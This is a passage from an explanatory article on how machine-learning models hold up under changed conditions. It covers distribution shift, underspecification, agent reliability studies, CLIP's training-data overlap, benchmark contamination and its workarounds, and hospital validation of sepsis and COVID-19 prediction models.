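R² is also higher when the compared models differ more, just as a classical reliability coefficient is higher when the students differ more. Suppose the new scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of one point. R² is 0.99 if the models' predicted scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, but 0.5 for a shortlist of similar models whose predicted scores have a standard deviation of one point. The line separates good models from bad ones but may not help much in choosing among the best.

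The medical data set Camelyon17 did not fit the pattern. It contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, and a model has to decide whether each image shows tumour. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on tissue from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging each type of model over ten training runs. Artificially varying the training images narrowed the spread but did not remove it.

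### Scores that move in opposite directions

Testing only under training-like conditions can even lead a developer to choose the model that does worse elsewhere. Suppose two diagnostic models are trained at a hospital where nurses use the bedside scanner mostly for patients with pneumonia. One model uses only signs of which scanner took the image, and it is right 90 percent of the time at that hospital but 40 percent at a second one. The other uses only the appearance of the lungs and is right 85 percent of the time at both. A developer who compares their scores only at the first hospital will choose the model that relies on the scanner.

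In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that the creators of the Camelyon17 data set had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals differed little between versions, so the team also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a much wider range. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose along with accuracy at the training hospitals, then peaked and fell.

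The pattern is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends vanished. What remained was a vertical streak of models with similar training-like scores and very different scores elsewhere. An earlier large study had reported just such a streak and no trade-off. Including that study's findings, Teney and colleagues describe five patterns:

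| Pattern across models | Likely reason | Use of the training-like score |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise together | The change is mild | Shows which model will do better |
| Similar training-like scores, different scores elsewhere | Several clues work in training but only some work elsewhere | Cannot separate these models |
| Every model does badly elsewhere | The change is severe | Almost none |
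| No clear trend | Several clues work, and the task is hard to learn | Very little |
| One score falls as the other rises | A clue that helps in training misleads elsewhere | Favours the wrong model |

They found opposite movement, to varying degrees, on four of five further data sets. Researchers already use all five to study distribution shift, so the result doesn't show how often a hospital or a bank would meet the problem. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that opposite movement can occur when data is noisy and the model picks up irrelevant features. For a simple linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the error under changed conditions when both are present.

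Developers commonly stop training when the model's score on held-out data that resembles the training data is highest, and they choose between versions by the same score. On Camelyon17, this could mean training past the point where the model would have done best at another hospital.

### Models that look alike until the conditions change

Models trained with the same recipe can get similar test scores but behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

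The team then tested the copies on sentences written to expose a shortcut. A model can do well on ordinary examples by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This assumption fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs that only swap the subject and the object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

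Comparing the copies' individual answers on ordinary sentences would have revealed little about how they differed. Any two copies agreed on 93.1 percent of the examples on average, and all 100 were right about the same 6,526 of the 9,815. The differences were concentrated in one of the shortcut test's six main categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five. A team that tested only one of those five would have concluded that retraining made little difference.

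A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), analyzes the same 100 models and suggests that they learned two distinct strategies. The copies that used grammar and the copies that relied on shared words occupied separate basins, which are regions of parameter values where the training error is low. Both strategies solved the training task about equally well, so the training error gave no basis for favoring one of them.

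D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name. A task is underspecified when the training data and the training-like test don't determine which of many models is right. Similarly, a request for two numbers that add up to 10 doesn't determine whether to choose 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. Choosing between them requires a further condition. For models, a test at another hospital can provide one.

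In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested how much retraining matters under familiar conditions by training a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. Jordan then split the test images in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their lead was almost entirely luck.

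Jordan also worked out how much of the variation was real. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of images. If a run's errors on different images are independent, its score will vary by chance with a variance of:

chance variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Subtracting this variance from the observed variance leaves, after a small correction, the variance in true accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of observed accuracy was 0.149 percentage points, and that of true accuracy was about 0.033. Repeating the training and keeping the best run would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images of the same kind.

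The real differences between networks grew under changed conditions. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.071 on Recht and colleagues' new images, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. Jordan reports that the reason is unknown. Differences were small under familiar conditions, except when fine-tuning a large version of BERT, which was so unstable that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

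Even on drawings, among the pairs of networks from 50 runs, only about one would differ by more than a point, whereas the scores of McCoy and colleagues' copies spanned 66 points. How much retraining changes the results depends heavily on whether the new conditions separate strategies that training did not decide between. Developers can't tell this from scores under training-like conditions, so they have to test several retrained models under the new ones.

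### Five measures on more than 500 models

Accuracy under changed conditions is only one of the properties that people call reliability. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured five on each of more than 500 image models, using the wildlife, satellite and tissue tasks:

- accuracy on training-like data
- the retention ratio, averaged over two real changes of conditions and one artificial one
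- the share of accuracy that survives an attacker's deliberate changes to the image
- calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- the ability to flag images that have nothing to do with the task

Most pairs of measures were only weakly correlated, with R² below 0.2. Calibration and the retention ratio were positively correlated on all three tasks, while accuracy under training-like conditions and resistance to attack were weakly negatively correlated. Corso and colleagues take the result as evidence of underspecification, since developing a model for one property seems to leave the others free to vary.

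That reading needs two qualifications. First, before calculating R², the team sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average, which removes any tendency for some methods to be better at everything. Second, some methods were better at everything. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the average of the five scores by 0.12 over the best ordinary model. Starting from a large model already trained on other images raised it by about 0.08, as did training on artificially varied images.

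A low correlation with the retention ratio doesn't contradict the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found between accuracy under training-like conditions and accuracy under new ones. If every model kept 80 percent of its accuracy under the new conditions, the training-like score would predict the new score perfectly, but the retention ratio would be 0.80 for every model and so could not correlate with anything. When Corso and colleagues plotted the two accuracies against each other, they saw clear lines for the wildlife and satellite tasks but a wide scatter for the tissue images.

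They also found that accuracy under one changed condition predicted accuracy under another less well than accuracy under training-like conditions did. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images, for example, may be a poor predictor of accuracy on images from a new hospital. A single test under changed conditions therefore cannot replace a test under the conditions a buyer expects.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre that funded the study, published a summary for policymakers. In it, CSET mainly warns against treating reliability as a single, easily measured property and against setting one technical specification for all uses. CSET also infers that if improving one measure seldom improves the others, unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve either.

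The general warning still holds, but some training methods help more broadly than the summary suggests. It describes almost all of them as improving only a single measure, and gives training on artificially varied images as an example that brought no clear gain in calibration. But Corso and colleagues report that the best models trained on such images improved on nearly every measure, with the largest gains in calibration.

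### The dispute over language models

Researchers now disagree about whether robustness comes free with better performance. Rabanser and colleagues think it does not. They tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and the team used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked. Besides running each task five times, they reworded it in five ways, made tools fail, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. For each kind of change they calculated a retention ratio with a ceiling:

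robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy under the change / original accuracy)

The overall reliability score gives equal weight to robustness, consistency between runs, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

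Robustness is a minor part of that result. Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with failed tools and altered formats, so those two scores had little room to rise. The tool failures were also mild. Each call had a 20 percent chance of a fault, but the published code retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so only about 2 percent of calls failed for good (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The models differed mainly in how well they handled reworded instructions, which account for one ninth of the overall score. Rewording cost most of the leading models little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a great deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a customer-service agent has few possible actions, whereas a research agent that misreads a question slightly may start an entirely different search.

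#### Robustness as a by-product

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 100 questions from each of six data sets. The tasks ranged from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of stray characters and two temperature settings. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

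Across combinations of model and data set, performance accounted for 92.4 percent of the variance in robustness. On film reviews, every model was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, and 81 to 94 percent of answers never changed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that once models master a task, robustness on it follows, and that researchers could spend less effort measuring it separately.

The relationship between accuracy and robustness is partly arithmetic. Each question has only one right answer, so if a model's answer changes across the 24 versions of a question, at least one of its answers is wrong. The share of questions with changing answers can therefore be at most 24 times the error rate. A model with 99 percent accuracy, for example, must be robust on at least 76 percent of questions. Below about 96 percent accuracy, the arithmetic no longer guarantees any robustness, so the pattern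 on the harder data sets is an empirical finding.

The team also compared the models with a random baseline, the accuracy raised to the power 24, which is about 48 percent for a model with 97 percent accuracy. All the models did far better, which means that their errors are concentrated on particular questions. The baseline assumes that every question is equally hard, and the repeated-run experiments had already shown that this assumption fits badly.

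A larger problem is that the 92.4 percent comes mainly from comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Average accuracy ranged from 97 percent on film reviews to 45 percent on the science questions, but on most tasks the models scored fairly close to one another. The figure therefore shows that models are steadier on easy tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models on the same task will also be steadier. On one reading test, two OpenAI models were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one was robust on 78 percent of questions and the other on 56 percent.

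Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also report results for 14 models from an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which allow models to be compared within a single task. Across the models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on general questions about Wikipedia tables, but about −0.1 on questions about financial reports. The second figure is largely due to one small model that got only 4 percent of the financial questions right but had the highest robustness score, because it was consistently wrong. Without that model, the correlation on financial questions is about 0.6.

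#### How far the two studies conflict

| | Rabanser and colleagues | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 commercial models | 9 open-weight models |
| Tasks | Web research and customer service, using tools | Questions with short, fixed answers |
| What changes | Wording, failed tools, data formats | Wording, worked examples, stray characters, temperature |
| Meaning of robustness | Share of accuracy that survives | Same answer to all 24 versions |
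| Main comparison | Newer and older models on the same tasks | Easy and hard tasks |

The two definitions of robustness can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 60 with a new wording, but not the same 60. Its retention ratio is a perfect 1.00. But up to 80 tasks may have switched between success and failure, so the results under the two wordings may agree on only 20 percent of tasks.

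Both studies may be right about what they measured, because models can be steadier on easier tasks even if the newest ones are only slightly steadier than their predecessors on a hard task that none of them has mastered. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their results may not extend to tool use or to commercial models, which is all that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

The two studies come closest to disagreeing about task difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness on GAIA has no systematic relation to how hard the tasks are, which seems to contradict the idea that robustness follows from mastery. However, their more detailed results show this stability across difficulty levels only for failed tools and altered formats. Rewording, the only kind of change both studies tested, is an exception.

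Their practical advice does conflict. If robustness improves with accuracy, developers can focus on accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, because an agent that is always right is also consistent. Current agents are well short of that limit on realistic tasks, and researchers replace benchmarks with harder ones once agents master them. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks, which would let its owner add safeguards for those tasks. The auditing results in the previous section support this reply, since two models that performed similarly on one attempt performed very differently over eight.

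In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think unreliability would stop mattering somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 99 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure, compared with 95 percent for an agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

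The post also concedes that progress on reliability can be slower than progress on accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. If the trend at the time continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

Testing agents that have nearly mastered a realistic task, and scoring both retained accuracy and agreement between answers, would best separate the two positions. Customer service is the closest case so far, and the small losses from rewording there are what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict. But there are only 26 tasks, so a single task changes the accuracy of any one run by almost four percentage points.

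## When nobody can say which conditions resemble training

Testers of large language and image models often can't tell whether a test resembles the training data. Developers train these models on much of the public web, and many don't publish the data, so a tester may not know whether it included drawings or problems similar to those in the test, or even the test itself. By contrast, a team that trained a pneumonia model on one hospital's X-rays can tell that a second hospital's X-rays are different.

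### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers often call test data "out-of-distribution" if its distribution differs from that of the training data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition. They warn that people may think they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four types:

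| Type | What the test contains | Example for a pneumonia model trained at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | Familiar inputs after a deliberate change | The same hospital's X-rays with added blur |
| Related | Inputs from another source, for the same task | X-rays from a second hospital |
| Complement | Inputs outside what the model was trained to handle | X-rays of knees |
| Synthetic | Inputs that researchers construct | Computer-made X-rays in which signs of the bedside scanner appear only with healthy lungs |

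The usual definition covers far too much if taken literally. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, writes the condition as:

p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x)

The condition is met whenever an input x has a different frequency in the training data than in the other data. A hospital meets it by seeing slightly more elderly patients in April than in March, or by starting to send knee X-rays. Mukhoti therefore separates altered images that keep their correct label from images of categories absent from training.

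Different types of unfamiliar data also call for different behaviour. A good pneumonia model should stay accurate on lung images from a second hospital but decline to diagnose an image of a knee. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) contrasts these two aims and notes that detecting unfamiliar data has become a popular alternative to staying accurate on it.

All four types depend on what the training data contained. Blurred X-rays are a change for a model trained only on sharp ones, but not for one trained on thousands of blurred ones. A mathematical description of out-of-distribution language data "remains elusive", according to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024).

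Nobody can precisely sort test questions by how closely they resemble the training data when a model is trained on the web, but researchers can if they write all the training data themselves. In one puzzle from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model turns APPL into NCCY by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then into CCYN by moving the first letter to the end. A test that uses the same sequence of rules as training is in distribution. It is partly out of distribution if training included some of the rules but not the whole sequence, and fully out if training included none of them.

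### Removing similar images from the training data

CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions from the web, which is full of drawings. It may therefore have trained on many drawings, which could explain why it recognised them far better than classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs. Many researchers took this result as a sign of robustness.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked how closely CLIP's training data resembled the tests. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images on which others had trained open versions of CLIP. Of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test, 3.1 percent had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04 percent had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the drawings with no close match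 in LAION and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate.

The team then removed the closest images and trained CLIP again. They scored the similarity s of two images by comparing the numerical descriptions that a CLIP model gives them, with duplicates scoring close to 1. Their rule was:

remove web image x if s(t, x) > max over z in ImageNet of s(t, z), for any test drawing t

If the closest ImageNet picture to a test drawing had a similarity score of 0.6, for example, the researchers removed every web image whose similarity to that drawing was above 0.6. The remaining web images were no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet's images were. The rule removed 8.3 million of about 201 million web images.

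The retrained model got 44.8 percent of the drawings right, down from 50.2 percent. A classifier trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14 percent. CLIP's effective robustness, its margin over that prediction, therefore fell from about 36 percentage points to 31, so about 85 percent of the apparent robustness remained.

#### Removing the whole style

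Some of the same researchers challenge that result in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the first experiment removed images that closely matched a test drawing but left millions of other drawings. If the test included a sketch of a dog, for example, CLIP could still learn from sketches of cats.

They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Even after the first study's most extensive pruning, at least 6.4 percent of the remaining images were renditions. The team then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing misplaced images from the tests:

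| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

On most rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the model trained on random web images. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Poor training data can't explain the lower accuracy, because the photographs-only model did slightly better than the others on photographs. On labelled examples, 98 percent of the images the filter accepted as photographs were photographs, so about a million of the 57 million training images may have been something else. A clean set might have lowered the rendition score further.

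Both results can be true, because CLIP needs drawings in its training data but not near copies of the test drawing. A test on drawings therefore differs greatly from training if "similar" means the same picture, but only slightly if it means the same style. The 2023 paper had anticipated this difficulty and did not claim to measure performance on a truly new style, because its authors saw no clear way to decide whether sketches include tattoos, or small drawings on objects in photographs.

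A medical model trained on X-rays from hundreds of hospitals would raise the same problem. Even if researchers removed every near copy of a test image from the training data, other patients' images from the same make of scanner would remain.

### When models have different training data

Measuring effective robustness also requires a baseline test from which to predict the score on the new test. This requirement is a problem when the models being compared were trained on data from different sources.

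Suppose one pneumonia model is trained at hospital A and another at hospital B. The first is 90 percent accurate at A and 80 percent at B, the second is 80 percent accurate at A and 90 percent at B, and both are 82 percent accurate at a third hospital. If we compare the third hospital with A, the first model loses eight points and the second gains two, so the second looks more robust. If we compare it with B instead, the first looks more robust.

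In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal in real models. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images as the changed condition. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the starting test, and the ImageNet models mostly did when YFCC was. A model tends to score lower on a starting test unlike its training data. That lowers the accuracy predicted for it on the new images, so its actual accuracy there looks better by comparison.

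Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict from both tests at once:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100 percent. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to many models. When the predictions used only ImageNet scores, models trained on LAION images beat them by an average of 5.96 points across four changed test sets. When the predictions also used scores from a LAION test, the average advantage was zero. On ImageNet-R, which consists mainly of renditions, the share of variation the predictions accounted for rose from 22 to 98 percent.

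The LAION models were just as accurate on drawings as before, but the explanation of their accuracy changed. The added test came from LAION, which contains many drawings, so the test probably measured some of the models' skill with drawings directly. Shi and colleagues say their method requires full knowledge of every model's training data, which rules it out for most commercial models.

### Test questions in the training data

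A language model's training data may contain the test questions and their answers. Two studies from 2024 looked for signs of this using GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, similar to those in the GSM8K benchmark. The new problems closely matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Other volunteers solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

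Some models lost up to 8 percent on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time lost very little. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests partial memorisation. But Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have learned to reason well enough that leaks no longer mattered, or their developers may have filtered the data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of memorisation, and its maker is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

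In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was on the high side of the range of accuracies on the altered versions. For GPT-4o, the difference between original and altered problems was negligible.

If each model had an even chance of landing on either side, 21 or more of the 25 would land on a given side about once in 2,200 times. But the models were not independent, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those problems had slightly easier numbers, most models would do better on them even without a leak. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing numbers from similar ranges.

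### Four workarounds

Testers have several ways to reduce the effect of leaks, but each has gaps. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), according to its subtitle, classifies leaks by the safeguard each one defeats.

#### Questions from after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training data ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) lists LiveBench and LiveCodeBench among the tests that regularly add recent questions or programming problems. It uses newly published text itself, and measures how well a model could compress it:

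bits needed = −Σ log₂ P(token)

A token takes one bit to encode if the model gave it a probability of one half, and three bits if the model gave it a probability of one eighth. Better predictions need fewer bits, and nobody has to write an answer key to count them. But the count measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it would answer a patient's question correctly.

A recent date shows that a question is new, but not that it is unlike the training data. This month's programming problem may need the same solution as one from five years ago. New questions may also be harder. Suppose a model with a January cutoff solves 70 percent of last year's problems and 60 percent of this spring's. If a model with a July cutoff also does ten points worse on the spring problems, they are probably just harder. If it does equally well on both sets, it becomes more likely that the first model did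 better on last year's problems because they were in its training data.

A tester who uses questions newer than a model's training cutoff has to trust the cutoff date the developer states. The questions are no longer new for later models that train on them. A model that can search the web during the test may also find the answers without having trained on them.

A benchmark's publication date can provide a similar check. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares scores across benchmarks to look for unusual rises after one of them is published. Such a rise could come from leaked questions or from developers training models on that kind of task.

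#### Private test sets

Keeping questions off the web prevents developers from collecting them by accident. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested twenty models from ten providers on questions that their creator had kept private until publication. It also compared models with different training cutoffs to check for remaining leaks. But listed companies usually publish their annual reports, so a model's training data may include a report even if it doesn't include the questions about it.

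Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, believing that companies don't normally train on such queries, but held back a few problems in case they did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. A private test protects against leaks only while it stays private, and during that time outsiders can't check the answers.

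Errors in a new test's answers can look like evidence of a leak. If 7 percent of the answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem would score 93 percent, and a reader might conclude that it had memorised the old test. New questions therefore need careful checking. About a third of the 2,108 problems first written for GSM1k failed a check because a second person got a different answer.

Established tests have the same problem. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found faults in all six, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Because of these faults, the benchmarks substantially understated what leading models could do.

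#### Altered and generated questions

Templates provide an almost unlimited supply of questions and show whether a model can apply the same steps to new numbers. A model that has memorised only the final answers will fail, but one that has memorised the method for each of the 100 templates will pass and may still fail on a problem with a different structure. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that changing numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

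Generating whole new problems covers more of that range. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for signs of memorisation. The test hides one answer option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it word for word. All three models succeeded much less often on the new questions than on three existing benchmarks.

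A correct guess is only weak evidence of a leak, because a model shown the options 10, 20 and 30 might guess 40 without having seen the question. The researchers suspect that such patterns explain the few correct guesses on their own questions. A low rate of correct guesses suggests that a model has not memorised the questions, but it doesn't show that the questions require different skills from those in training.

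#### Searching open training data

Some developers publish their training data, which lets researchers look directly for leaked test questions. The simplest method searches for shared strings of words, but it misses questions with the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning. They took the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open language model, and converted each item into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content had similar lists.

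They found equivalents for 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site, and all of those from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Some of the MBPP matches are probably coincidental, since many textbooks contain the same simple exercises.

Finding an equivalent of a test question in the training data doesn't show that it raised the score, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained models further on equivalents of some test questions, then scored the models on other questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points in controlled experiments and by 10 to 11 points when equivalents made up a realistic share of the training data, although the effect varied between benchmarks. Most of the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks that test similar skills.

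This finding also weakens the other three workarounds. A new question in the style of an old benchmark can be easier for a model that was trained on that benchmark, even if the question never leaked. GSM1k matched GSM8K so closely that people could hardly tell them apart, which made it a good test for memorised answers but a poor one for learning specific to that style of question. A tester would also need a different benchmark of the same skill to detect that kind of learning.

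A search that finds no equivalents of the test items in the training data is hard to interpret, because they may be in a part of the data that nobody searched, or just below the similarity threshold the researchers chose. The drawings in CLIP's training data also show that training data can help a model on a test without containing anything close to an individual test item.

### What a paper can claim without the training data

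A team that doesn't know a model's training data can still measure the model's accuracy on a population it defines, as long as it draws the test cases independently of the model. For example, it can use a new random sample of patients, even if the developer discloses nothing. Test questions that leaked into the training data aren't independent, because they helped shape the model.

The pneumonia team could write that the model was correct for 92 percent of 4,612 adults chosen at random from those a hospital X-rayed in October, with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The team should add that the images had never left the hospital before the test. This claim does not address whether the patients resemble those in the training data.

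A team can also report the difference between two tests. If accuracy falls from 95 to 91 percent when the numbers in a problem change, the retention ratio is 91/95, or about 0.96, regardless of the training data. The paper should describe the second test as changed relative to the first and avoid calling either one "training-like" or "out-of-distribution". Farquhar and Gal offer a template for stating which kinds of shift a study covers, and a team without access to the training data could fill it in by comparing the new test with a named public one.

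Claims about leaks should be just as specific. A team can search the later-stage training data and report that it found no close matches, but a search usually can't show that the model had never seen the problems.

Without the training data, researchers can't truthfully claim that a good score shows an ability to handle new kinds of input. The version of CLIP trained on random web images would have looked robust to anyone who didn't know that its training data included drawings. The version trained without drawings was less than half as accurate on the same tests. A hospital that plans to buy a new type of scanner faces this uncertainty, because it can't tell whether a model did well on its current scanners because it learned about lungs or because its training data included images from those scanners.

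## What systems in use show

A system in use receives whatever patients, roads or tasks come along, so its inputs differ from the training data in ways that no experimenter chose. People also act on its output, which can change both its later inputs and the results that researchers use to judge it. Medicine has the longest record of observing systems in use. One of its best-documented cases is a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

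### One sepsis model, several hospitals

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software that 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems use. Its sepsis model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

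The model raised an alert in 18 percent of the stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, only 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the groups disagreed about the onset and timing of sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking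 in predictive power*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They used the same definition of sepsis everywhere and set the alert threshold at each system to catch 60 percent of cases:

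| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

All four systems had tuned the model, but their results still differed. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops later in a hospital stay.

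The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Michigan's AUC of 0.82 therefore excludes 30 percent of its sepsis cases, compared with 10 percent at Emory.

The researchers tested the first version at the same four systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A buyer who saw only the best result would have had no reason to doubt Epic's original figures.

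### COVID-19 screening in four hospital groups

None of the four systems ran the second version untuned, so Wong and colleagues could not measure how much the tuning helped. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared tuned and untuned versions of another model, which uses vital signs and routine blood tests to predict whether an emergency patient has COVID-19. Their records came from four groups of English hospitals.

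The team trained a small neural network on each group's patients and set its threshold to catch 85 percent of infections. They tested each network at the other three groups in three ways: unchanged, with a new threshold based on local patients, and after fine-tuning on half of the local training data. In the table, each figure for imported networks is an average over the three networks from the other groups.

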